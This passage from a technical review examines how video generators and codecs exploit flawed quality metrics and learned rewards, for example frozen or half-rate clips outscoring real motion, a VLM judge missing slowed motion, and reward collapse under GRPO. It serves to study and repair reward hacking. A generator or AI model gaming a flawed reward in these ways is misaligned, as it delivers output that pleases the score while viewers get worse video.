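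Training only the encoder did less damage, probably because the unchanged decoder could still produce only the kind of images it had learned to make. For Cheng2020, NEG rose to 82.83 and PSNR fell to 29.22. The last few layers of the decoder caused most of the damage. Retraining just the final block of Cheng2020, which has about 10,000 parameters, reduced PSNR to 23.49, so being able to change pixels directly seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

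The mixed objective prevented the collapse even though four fifths of its weight was still on NEG. It kept between 38% and 73% of the gain in NEG and lost only about half a decibel of PSNR. The other two terms guard against the collapse because the patterns that inflate NEG also greatly increase pixel error. A small weight on a second metric can be enough if that metric heavily penalises the flaws that the first doesn't detect.

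Fingscheidt and colleagues judged sample images by eye, without testing on a panel of viewers, so the size of any real improvement is unclear. Their safeguard also needs an original for comparison, and clips generated from a text prompt have none.

### When a higher score is deserved

Li writes that sharpening and contrast changes can improve a picture for viewers if applied properly, but that VMAF wrongly keeps rewarding them when they are overdone. The popularity of tone mapping in Siniukov and colleagues' test supports the claim that enhancement can help. NEG has the opposite flaw, since its score doesn't rise when enhancement makes a picture look better than the original.

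Netflix recommends NEG for comparing encoders, where enhancement would obscure how well each one compresses, and standard VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together. In Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model*, video compression consultant Jan Ozer would similarly use standard VMAF for everyday encoding settings and NEG for comparing encoders or preprocessing, but would also have people watch the results. Siniukov and colleagues caution that viewers tend to choose the more attractive picture, even if it departs from what the film-makers intended.

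### VMAF v1

Netflix released a new generation of models, VMAF v1, in June 2026, according to the news in its *VMAF* repository. The old models remain available, with their own documentation. Fora Soft's *VMAF explained* reports that the new models also account for colour and banding.

Both additions fill gaps that refitting the old features could not have closed. The earlier models measured only brightness, so an encoder could have turned a film black and white without lowering its score. Banding means visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient, such as a clear sky. *Banding vs. Quality* (2022) had already found that a simple weighted sum of VMAF and a separate banding detector, CAMBI, was enough to fit viewers' ratings of videos with this fault.

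The v1 models also cover more viewing conditions. Netflix's documentation, as Fora Soft summarises it, lists versions for a 1080p screen, a phone and a 4K screen at two viewing distances. One of the 4K versions extends the scale to 110 to show what 4K adds over 1080p. Others handle high frame rates, but Netflix acknowledges that they don't yet fully capture how viewers perceive the extra frames. Netflix added models for high-dynamic-range video in October 2026. Scores from v1 and the older models aren't comparable, so a developer who switches has to rescore old videos.

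Zvezdakova, Siniukov, Fingscheidt and their colleagues attacked the older generation of VMAF, so their results don't show how well v1 would withstand the same filters or a decoder trained to exploit it.

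## A composite reward that prefers frozen clips: video editing

Like VMAF, an instruction-guided video editor needs an original video. It takes this source and a written instruction, such as "make his coat red", and returns a changed version. If the instruction doesn't mention movement, the man in the coat should keep walking as he did in the source. Li and colleagues (not the Li who wrote the Netflix memo) tested whether rewards for editing detect when this kind of movement stops.

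Li and colleagues' composite reward combines terms for following the instruction, preserving the source and staying consistent from frame to frame (the temporal term). They standardised the scores before combining them but don't give the weights.

### The motion ladder

The test used 120 edits, 15 from each of eight editing models. Li and colleagues compared each edit with three copies of the same length: half-rate (every second frame shown twice), quarter-rate (every fourth frame shown four times) and frozen. They call the original and its copies a motion ladder, and they counted how often a reward ranked a copy first. Random ranking would put a copy first 75% of the time, because three of the four clips are copies.

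| Score | Original | Half-rate | Quarter-rate | Frozen | Copy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO frame similarity | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Composite | | | | | 97% |
| Composite without its temporal term | | | | | 62% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
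| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

The composite ranked a copy first in 97% of cases. (The paper's per-model figures are 100% for seven models and 93% for the eighth, which would average 99%.) In direct comparisons, it ranked the original above the half-rate copy in 6% of cases and above the frozen copy in 1%.

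A half-rate copy gets a better consistency score than the original, even though it looks choppier. Half of its frame-to-frame steps involve no change, and the other half jump across two frames. The average loss of similarity is 0.081, so each jump must lose about 0.16, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary step in the original. Doubling the gap between frames much less than doubles the loss, so the motionless steps bring the average below the original's. Warping error behaves in the same way.

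The other parts of the composite can't correct this. Every frame of a copy comes from the original, so the scores for matching the instruction and resembling the source hardly change along the ladder. When two clips tie on everything else, the temporal term determines which scores higher, however small its weight. Removing the term reduces failures to 62%, somewhat better than chance, but leaves nothing in the reward that measures movement. On edits from a newer model, UniVideo, removing it reduced failures only from 100% to 83%. Fitting non-negative weights to raters' judgements therefore could not have fixed this composite.

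VideoScore and VideoReward, which were trained on human judgements, did about as well as random choice. VideoReward's motion quality score did worst of its component scores, even though its annotators had been told to prefer clear movement to still scenes. Perhaps the score mainly responds to flicker and distortion between frames, which a frozen copy can't have. VideoReward's text alignment score did best, possibly because many of the prompts describe actions that a still picture can't show.

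A VLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, penalized complete freezing but not milder losses of motion. On UniVideo's edits, it gave the frozen copies the lowest score every time. But the half-rate copies averaged 5.38 out of 7, slightly above the originals' 5.29, and the quarter-rate copies tied with the originals.

### What viewers preferred

In Li and colleagues' study, 25 raters cast 500 votes on 100 pairs of clips. For each vote, a rater saw the editing instruction and two clips side by side, and chose the clip that carried out the instruction better.

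| Original compared with | Votes for the original |
|---|---|
| Half-rate copy | 96% |
| Quarter-rate copy | 98% |
| First frame animated with another video's motion | 100% |
| Another genuine edit (control) | 62% |

Li and colleagues dropped "about the same" answers, which could have inflated these figures, but their reported margins of error suggest that few people gave that answer. In the control, the preference for the first edit was within the range expected by chance, so the raters did not simply favour one position or label.

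On the 90 pairs with altered motion, the composite agreed with the majority of raters 32% of the time, VideoScore 46% and VideoReward 53%. The half-rate copies are the most worrying case for a developer because people rejected them almost unanimously, while all the tested rewards and the VLM judge had trouble telling them from the originals.

### Why the ratings did not reveal the problem

The usual validation would have given a developer little reason to suspect this. On the unaltered edits, the composite's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with human quality ratings, compared with 0.46 for VideoReward and 0.18 for VideoScore.

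The ratings come from *VE-Bench* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024), in which 24 people scored 1,170 edits from 1 to 10. Raters considered the match with the instruction, faithfulness to the source and video quality together, so their scores should reflect lost motion if it makes an edit worse. But the edits differ in many ways besides motion, and none is a copy of another with only the motion removed.

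The amount of motion in the unaltered edits had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.09). Its correlation with the composite was −0.32, so the bias against motion was present in these scores too. One can estimate how much the bias cost the composite by removing the part of its score that follows motion. Write $r_{ch}$ for the composite's correlation with human ratings, $r_{cm}$ for its correlation with motion and $r_{hm}$ for the correlation between ratings and motion. If all three are correlations of ranks, what remains of the composite correlates with the ratings at

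$$\frac{r_{ch}-r_{cm}r_{hm}}{\sqrt{1-r_{cm}^2}}=\frac{0.55-0.32\times 0.09}{\sqrt{1-0.32^2}}=0.55$$

As before, a composite with the bias and one without it would look equally good on this data, so collecting more ratings of ordinary edits wouldn't have helped tell them apart.

Viewers can dislike missing motion even though the amount of motion doesn't predict their ratings, because the right amount depends on the source video. An edit of a sprinter should move much more than an edit of a sleeping cat. Li and colleagues also measured how closely each edit's motion followed that of its source, and this did correlate with the ratings, at 0.40.

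### Optimising against the composite

The ladder shows that a frozen clip would score highest if one were available, but not whether an optimiser would find one. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods of increasing strength.

Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss of motion, but none of its candidates resembled the deliberately slowed copies. The candidates were UniVideo edits made with different settings. The result could be different with a generator that sometimes produces nearly still clips.

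In latent optimisation, which adjusts a clip's starting noise, the program spent 40 steps matching the clip's appearance to a reference edit, then 80 steps in which only the temporal term could improve. During those 80 steps, motion fell 55%, from 0.044 to 0.020, while the match with the text rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The VLM judge's scores did not reflect the loss of motion. An ordinary optimiser might remove less motion because it can also raise the reward by improving appearance.

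Li and colleagues fine-tuned by passing the reward's gradient back through the last denoising step to a small set of added weights. The table gives the change in motion for four rewards, including the repaired one described below. The UniVideo column covers only clips that had real movement to begin with.

| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
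| Optical-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Repaired reward model | +1% | +9% |

The 61% loss comes from very few clips. The paper reports $p=0.016$ for a result that held on every clip in this group, which matches six clips, since $(1/2)^6=0.016$. Over all the UniVideo clips, motion fell by 28%. The CogVideoX-2b results come from eight clips, and Li and colleagues do not explain why the composite increased motion there. The experiments therefore show that optimisation can exploit the bias, but they are too small and too different from one another to show that losses grow steadily as the method gets stronger.

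Another team met the same failure with a different score. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, worked with a quantity close to warping error. With $I$ for the brightness at a point and $\mathbf u$ for the velocity of the pixels there, it is

$$\delta=\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}+\mathbf u\cdot\nabla I$$

and it measures how much of the change in brightness the estimated motion fails to explain. In a still video, both terms are zero, so the score is perfect. When Ye and colleagues minimised $\delta$ directly, the generator produced blurry and static video. Real footage has some unexplained change because of lighting and camera noise, so they instead trained a network to distinguish the pattern of $\delta$ in real videos from that in generated ones, and used its output as the reward.

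A fall in measured motion can be hard to interpret. *GeoFlow*, a 2026 paper on keeping the geometry of generated scenes consistent, reports that training reduced average optical flow from 6.9 to 2.6 pixels, but argues that such figures are misleading because wobbling backgrounds, drifting textures and deforming objects also count as flow. Some of the motion that Li and colleagues' optimisers removed may also have been unwanted wobble. Their viewers judged artificially slowed copies, and nobody compared the optimised clips with the originals.

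### Why adding a motion term is not enough

The obvious remedy is to add a term that rewards movement. Suppose three clips match the instruction equally well: a man walking, a frozen picture of him, and the same picture shifted randomly by a few pixels in every frame. The numbers below are made up, and consistency has a weight of 1.

| Clip | Consistency | Motion | Reward without motion term | Motion weight 0.5 | Motion weight 2 |
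|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man walking | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.87 |
| Frozen picture | 1.00 | 0.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaken picture | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | **1.25** | **2.15** |

The walking man scores higher than the frozen picture at any motion weight above 0.26. But the shaken picture scores higher than the walking man at every weight, because it does better on both terms. Its frames all show the same pose, which keeps consistency high, and the shaking produces plenty of optical flow. Fitting the weights to raters' judgments would therefore not help.

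Camera movement offers a similar shortcut. *RECAP-Forcing* (2026), a paper on long videos, points out that panning raises dynamic degree without improving the video. To check its own results, it fits a single transformation to the whole picture, attributes the flow this explains to the camera, and counts the rest as object movement. This detects a smooth pan and would also detect the shaken picture, but not an object that wobbles on its own.

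Multiplying the amount of motion by its quality can put the walking man first. If his motion scores 0.9 for coherence and the shaking scores 0.2, a motion weight of 0.5 gives the walking man $0.87+0.5\times0.50\times0.9=1.10$, compared with 1.01 for the shaken picture and 1.00 for the frozen one.

In *Stream4D*, Ban, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried both ways of combining the terms on generators that produce video in successive chunks. Their reward is the sum of terms for consistency with a reconstructed moving 3D scene, motion, and the look of single frames. The motion term is a product of three factors. The first peaks at a typical amount of movement, the second penalises sudden changes of velocity, and the third penalises neighbouring points that move in different directions.

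A VLM judge scored how well the fine-tuned generators preserved object motion. Without the motion part of the reward, this score fell from 0.83 to 0.34 on one generator, from 0.77 to 0.45 on another and from 0.71 to 0.42 on the third, LongLive. When Ban and colleagues added the three motion factors instead of multiplying them, LongLive's motion score rose to 0.995, but the judge preferred its consistency over the untrained generator's for only 30.6% of prompts, compared with 74.2% for the product. On the first generator, though, the sum did nearly as well as the product.

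In 50 comparisons with the untrained LongLive, people preferred the version fine-tuned with the product reward 60% of the time overall, but found its motion more natural only 43% of the time. The same judge had given it win rates of 70% for consistency and 63% for motion.

### The repaired reward model

Li and colleagues started their repair from a reward model that they had trained on about 7,700 edits, each rated by about six people. The model uses Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model. They first checked whether its internal features contained enough information to detect missing motion. A linear classifier trained on these features distinguished originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy, but from half-rate copies with only 52.9%, which is close to chance. After more training on ladder pairs, with no other change, the model preferred the original to the half-rate copy only 47% of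 the time.

They therefore made three changes. First, the network receives the difference between neighbouring frames as an extra input:

$$\Delta_t=\tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$, and tanh limits very large differences. In a half-rate copy, every other difference is zero, so the missing motion is easy to detect.

Second, the network learns from pairs to score the original above an altered version, using the Bradley-Terry model. Some altered versions come from the ladder. Others contain fake motion, made by independently shifting each frame by up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. These are much like the shaken picture in the example, except that the frames come from a moving video.

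Third, an anchor keeps the new scores correlated with those of the earlier reward model on ordinary edits. Without it, the network could learn to detect motion well but stop measuring the other qualities that make an edit good.

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Prefers original to half-rate copy | Prefers original to fake motion | Correlation with human ratings |
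|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The version without frame differences shows that correlation with human ratings isn't enough to validate a model. It matches those ratings almost as well as the complete model, but it can't recognise a half-rate copy.

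On the 120 ladders, the complete model never ranked a copy first. It agreed with the majority of viewers on 87% of the pairs with altered motion. Its weakest result there was 77%, on clips animated with another video's motion. That motion is smooth but wrong for the scene, and the training examples contained only random shaking.

The model might be detecting repeated frames instead of judging motion, so Li and colleagues tested it on three alterations absent from its training. It preferred the original to clips with a frozen middle section in 91% of cases and to clips with short random freezes in 100%, but both kinds of altered clip contain repeated frames. The third alteration is more informative because it slows the video to a fifth of its speed and blends neighbouring frames, so no frame is an exact repeat. The model preferred the original in 95% of these cases, compared with 34% for the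 composite. However, blending leaves faint double images, which the model could also have used to identify the altered clips.

Li and colleagues partly fixed the problem with a simpler repair, adding a term to their earlier reward model that measured how well an edit's optical flow matched the source's. This reduced the share of ladders in which a copy came first from 51% to 31%, but the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Under latent optimisation, this version increased motion by 52%, so it prevented freezing but may have added too much motion. The method also needs a source video, which a text-to-video generator doesn't have.

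Fine-tuning against the complete model changed motion by only 1% on UniVideo's moving clips, but it did not improve the match with the text, which rose by 0.05 under the composite. A generator that had barely changed would give the same result, so preserved motion alone doesn't show that the repaired reward is useful for training. On CogVideoX-2b, the match with the text rose by 0.02 and motion by 9%. Li and colleagues did not test the complete model under latent optimisation or ask people to judge the fine-tuned generators.

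### Scoring a static clip

Developers can look for this kind of failure by deliberately making a bad clip and scoring it. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that generates first-person video from one image and an instruction, such as putting a can back in its place. The composite reward has four parts: reaching the goal, keeping the surroundings unchanged, plausible cause and effect, and visual quality. A VLM judge, GPT-5.5, supplies most of the scores.

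To test whether a video could score well by showing the finished task without performing it, Shen and colleagues made a clip that repeats an image of the target state throughout. It scored 0.82 for resembling the target, but only 0.21 for cause and effect and 0.30 for keeping the surroundings unchanged. Its total was 0.44, well below the median of 0.68 for the generator's own clips. Unlike the editing composite, this reward has a part that requires something to happen, because an object may change only after a visible action.

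The reward also correlated at 0.80 with people's average ratings, but the editing composite shows why the static clip is still worth testing. A developer can run this test before any training. Shen and colleagues do not say whether they ran theirs before training.

Their clip was fairly easy to reject. The target image may show a different place from the starting image, and the reward explicitly penalises details that appear only in the target. This probably explains part of the low score for the surroundings. A clip that repeats the starting image would be harder to reject, because it would keep the surroundings perfectly and contain no implausible movement, so only the goal score would clearly count against it. Half-rate copies would be even harder to reject, as they were for the VLM judge in Li and colleagues' test.

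## Reinforcement learning against weighted and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a generator against any score, whereas the reward-gradient fine-tuning that Li and colleagues tried on video editors needs a differentiable one. A common reinforcement learning method for video is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first used on language models.

### How GRPO trains a generator

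For each prompt, the program generates a group of $G$ clips and scores them. A clip's advantage is the distance between its reward $r_i$ and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes clips with a positive advantage likelier and clips with a negative one less likely. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability that the updated network produces clip $i$, divided by the probability under the network that generated it. The program maximises

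$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}_{[1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon]}(\rho_i)\,A_i\Big)-\beta D$$

The clipping removes any gain from changing a video's probability by more than a small factor at once. $D$ measures how far the network has drifted from the pretrained one, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that drift.

These probabilities require some randomness during denoising, so GRPO adds noise that an ordinary sampler may not use. In *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2025) used GRPO on a generator with 13.6 billion parameters. The team gave every clip in a group the same starting noise and added fresh noise at only one of the first six denoising steps, so the clips differed only because of that added noise. The update then shifted the network's prediction towards the added noise that led to above-average clips and away from the noise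 that led to the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give small reward differences the same weight as large ones. Rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, but so do rewards of 0.499, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.501. If a reward model can't reliably detect a difference of 0.001, the generator learns from the reward model's errors as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

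### Weighting advantages instead of raw scores

When the LongCat team used only HPSv3, a reward model for still images, the generator learned to make nearly static videos. Adding a reward for motion quality counteracted this. The final version used four rewards, two of which came from HPSv3. One of these scored how good the frames look, and the other how well the best 30% of them match the caption. The other two rewards, for motion and text alignment, came from versions of VideoReward (also known as VideoAlign) that the team had trained further on its own annotations. The team gave the motion model greyscale clips to keep it from favouring certain colours.

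The team standardises each reward $k$ separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k^{\max}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the group's average for that reward. The divisor $\sigma_k^{\max}$ is the reward's largest standard deviation within any group in the current batch. All four weights $w_k$ are 1.

A made-up group of four clips shows why the order of these steps matters:

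| Clip | Image score | Motion score | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly still | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Slow walk | 8.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Brisk walk | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Distorted walk | 8.0 | 0.3 | −1.70 | −2.02 |

The last column uses the group's own standard deviations. If the program adds the raw scores, the still clip scores highest, because image scores vary more than twice as much as motion scores. *Decomposer (2026)*, a paper on symbolic music, warns of the same effect. To avoid it, *GDPO (2026)* standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, then rescales the total across the batch.

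Standardising rewards within one group still amounts to weighting them, since each raw score gets a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$, as in the z-score vote among video metrics. Nobody has fitted these weights to what viewers want. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies (2026)* calls the procedure implicit weighting and notes that conflicts between rewards remain.

Dividing by each group's own standard deviation also makes the raw weights change from prompt to prompt. If four portraits have motion scores between 0.50 and 0.52, those differences count as much as the difference between a gallop and a standstill in another group. The LongCat team avoids this by using the same divisor for every prompt in the batch, so a group in which motion hardly varies contributes little to what the generator learns about motion.

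### Do several rewards restrain each other?

The LongCat team argues that rewards constrain one another, which makes any single one harder to exploit. It supports this with example clips and curves of each reward during training, but doesn't report how much motion the clips contained. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) support the argument with measurements. They found that rewards for preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos, and that adding a reward based on tracking motion raised both dynamic degree and the overall VBench score.

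The restraint a motion reward provides depends on its correlations with the other rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (2026)* points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in a sum. To a first approximation, selecting clips by their total reward raises each reward in proportion to its covariance with that total. Suppose the LongCat team's four rewards are weighted equally and each have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the two from HPSv3 correlate at 0.8 with each other, motion correlates at −0.5 with both, and text alignment is uncorrelated with the rest. The covariance with the total is then 1.3 for each HPSv3 reward but $1-0.5-0.5=0$ for motion, so training would not increase the motion reward. Doubling the weight on motion would raise its covariance with the total to 1.

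These correlations are invented, and the LongCat team's clips suggest that its motion reward had an effect. Still, there is reason to check, because in Li and colleagues' editing study the original VideoReward motion score nearly always ranked a slowed or frozen copy first. If the team's extra training did not change this tendency, the motion reward would have added to the bias towards stillness.

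*KVPO* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2026) combined HPSv3 with VideoReward's motion and text scores, partly to prevent reward hacking, and added a penalty for drift. On short clips from the generator LongLive, the image reward rose by 15% and the motion reward by 5%, while VBench's quality score fell from 81.89 to 81.44. In a separate study of long videos, 32 participants chose the trained model's clips most often. A small drop in an automatic score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that viewers dislike the result.

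A better test of a composite reward is whether measures outside it improve too. Shen and colleagues, who tested their first-person video reward with a static clip, also checked this. After training, optical flow error fell from 4.03 to 2.94, and three other measures outside the reward improved, as did blind human ratings. They left out improvements in FVD and two other metrics because the reward included them. Their result shows that training on a composite reward can bring real gains, but not how much of the gain came from the rewards restraining each other.

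### Weights that change during training

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025; not the Li of the editing study), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, argue that fixed reward weights encourage the generator to take shortcuts. If motion rewards are too strong or come too early, it may learn to produce rapid flicker or a shaking camera, which raises the motion score but makes the video worse. The text-alignment reward can rise when the right objects appear, even if the scene is implausible. In their examples, raising either text alignment or motion reduced the other.

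They describe a second problem, saturation. As training proceeds, the clips in a group receive increasingly similar scores, and GRPO amplifies the small differences that remain.

Their method, TaRoS, recalculates the weights for every group. It arranges the rewards in order, starting with visual quality, on the grounds that viewers can judge motion and meaning only if the frames are clear. Reward $j$ gets the weight

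$$w_j=\frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{g_\ell}},\qquad g_j=h(\bar r_j-\tau_j)+\beta\,\big[S(r_j)-S(r_{j+1})\big]$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the group's average score, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, and $h$ is a smooth rising function such as a sigmoid. In this formula, $\beta$ controls how much the spread of the scores matters. $S$ measures that spread:

$$S(r)=\frac{\sqrt G-\lVert r\rVert_1/\lVert r\rVert_2}{\sqrt G-1}$$

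Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the scores' absolute values, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. $S$ is 0 if all clips score the same and 1 if only one clip scores above zero. A reward thus gains weight when the group scores well on it and when it separates the clips better than the next reward in the order.

The printed formula changes the weights very little. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, as the thresholds of about 0.75 suggest, and $h$ is a plain sigmoid. The value of $h$ then stays between 0.32 and 0.56, so this part of the formula can give one reward at most 1.27 times the weight of another. If half of 16 clips score 0.7 and half score 0.8, $S$ is 0.003, which shifts the weight by less than 0.2% even at the largest $\beta$ tested, 0.5. Li, Liang and colleagues may have used a steeper function, since they mention the sigmoid only as an example.

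They compared TaRoS with DanceGRPO, an earlier GRPO method that they say adds the rewards directly. Both methods trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the generator Wan2.1 on three rewards. The first three columns show VideoReward's scores, and the last shows the LAION aesthetic score, which was not a reward.

| Generator | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
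| Before training | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

With the direct sum, visual quality fell while the other two rewards rose, which fits the shortcut explanation. TaRoS improved all three. The difference in text alignment is large, but the 0.007 difference in motion quality is probably within the noise. In a separate test of TaRoS's settings, motion quality was 0.36 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.28 with $\beta=0.5$, which is below the untrained generator's score. Either the weights matter more than the printed formula implies, or results vary a lot between runs.

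The total VBench score was 79.58 before training. When the VLM judge Qwen2.5-VL-72B supplied the rewards, the score rose to 79.72 with DanceGRPO and to 80.56 with TaRoS. When VideoReward supplied them, the score fell to 79.46 with DanceGRPO and rose to 79.84 with TaRoS. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, TaRoS with the 72B judge raised the total from 81.46 to 82.09.

The tables for both Wan models omit dynamic degree, although the trade-off between motion and other qualities is one of the paper's main concerns. Dynamic degree also makes up too little of VBench's total score to be inferred from it. The user study is more reassuring, since its 65 raters found the motion better after TaRoS than in the untrained generator in 47.6% of comparisons and worse in 18.9%. They did not compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO, so the study doesn't show whether changing the weights helped.

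Li, Liang and colleagues also prefer the large VLM judge to VideoReward because the judge's scores depend less on subject matter. Across topics of real stock footage, the scores' coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 3.4 for the judge and up to 55.84 for VideoReward. But a judge that gave every video the same score would do even better on this test. GRPO also compares clips for the same prompt, which cancels much of any bias towards certain topics, unless the generator starts changing a video's subject to gain reward.

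### Noisy ratings and spikes in the reward

A reward model can also mislead GRPO by rating some good clips far above others for no good reason. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) traces part of this problem to the human ratings. Five annotators agreed 54.67% of the time when choosing between two clips, and 77.33% of the time when judging one clip at a time as pass or fail.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the comparisons seem to have allowed more answers. Fleiss's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

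$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Agreement corrected for chance was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for pass or fail. These values imply chance agreement of about 30% and 55%. With only two possible answers, chance agreement can't fall below 50%, so the comparisons must have offered a third, presumably a tie. Agreement is still higher for single judgements after the correction, but by a smaller margin.

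Lian and colleagues collected pass-or-fail judgements for 250,000 training videos and built pairs from them, often combining clips for different prompts. The ordinary Bradley-Terry method teaches the network to score passing clips above failing ones. It puts no limit on the differences among passing clips, so the network may give an unusually high score to those that share some superficial feature. To prevent this, they added pairs of two passing clips, each labelled as a tie. With $\Delta r$ for the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the loss for a tied pair is

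$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal.

Suppose a GRPO group has four clips, one that fails and scores 1, and three equally good ones that score 5, 5 and 7. Their advantages are −1.61, 0.23, 0.23 and 1.15, so one good clip gets most of the credit. If training with ties reduces the 7 to 5.5, the good clips' advantages become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.76. In a group with no failing clip, however, shrinking all the score differences by the same factor would not change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

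Lian and colleagues then trained the generator HunyuanVideo against several versions of their reward model. The human fidelity score comes from VBench-2.0, the successor to VBench, and averages scores for anatomy, clothing and whether a person's identity stays the same. The motion quality score comes from VideoReward.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Identity | Motion quality |
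|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Generator before training) | | 0.843 | 0.746 | −0.098 |
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.786 | 0.172 |
| Also ties between passing clips | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.330 |
| Also ties between failing clips | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.792 | 0.069 |

The reward models are almost equally accurate on pairs, but the generators trained against them differ clearly, so pair accuracy is a poor predictor of how a reward will work in training. Ties between failing clips probably hurt because one clip can be much worse than the other.

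About four fifths of the gain in human fidelity from the first kind of tie comes from identity, which is easiest to preserve when a person hardly moves. VideoReward's motion score can also rise when motion disappears. Lian and colleagues do not report dynamic degree, so some of the improvement in the table may have come from stiller clips.

### When the generator leaves the reward's range

*CoRe* shows what can happen when a reward model stays fixed while the generator changes. Like the one in *LatSearch*, its reward model scores noisy latents directly. It passes features from the generator's network to a small scoring network, called the head. *CoRe* trains the head on pairs of preferred and rejected videos, freezes it, and then fine-tunes Wan2.1 by passing the reward's gradient back through the last denoising step. This optimises the same kind of learned reward without using GRPO.

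| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality | Score of real clips | Score of generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 96.35 | 67.91 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 97.04 | 67.07 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 97.59 | 64.23 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The evaluation used 72 clips, so the number that VBench classed as moving fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose, as it does when a video stops moving. (Another table in the paper gives a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01 for a fixed reward at step 500. If those figures come from a second run, that run lost sharpness first and kept its motion for longer.)

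This happened even though the generator was also still training on its original task of removing noise from ordinary videos, which should keep it close to its starting point. Without this training, the reward rose to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The clips blurred by step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

*CoRe* attributes the failure to the generator producing clips outside the range on which the reward model was trained. In the reward model's feature space, generated clips drew closer together and formed a cluster separate from the real ones. In one fixed-reward run, only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The reward model's head had no training examples in the region of the new cluster, so it had not learned to give low scores there and scored all the clips uniformly high.

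The preference data may also have contributed to the loss of motion. *CoRe* calls its training videos real, but they come from VideoDPO's pairs of generated clips, and VideoDPO had already reduced motion in Yang and colleagues' test. A reward fitted to those pairs could favour still videos even within its training range. However, motion also fell in a run that used VisionReward's motion pairs, which counts against this explanation, though that run refitted the reward during training.

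### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

*CoRe*'s remedy is to keep training the head. Before each update of the generator, the head takes ten steps on the generator's latest clips and on the preference pairs. Write $\ell$ for the head's score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, $\hat x$ for a generated clip, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the preferred and rejected videos. The loss is

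$$\log\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

The first part trains the head to score the preferred video above the generated one. With this part alone, the head could learn to recognise generated clips by harmless artefacts. The second part makes it keep distinguishing better videos from worse ones.

Refitting alone did not prevent the collapse. In two runs that trained the generator towards a fixed target score of 0.9, dynamic degree rose to 83.72 and 89.67, then fell to 16.67 and 19.44. Scores for real and generated clips stayed near 0.55, so every step still trained the generator to score higher.

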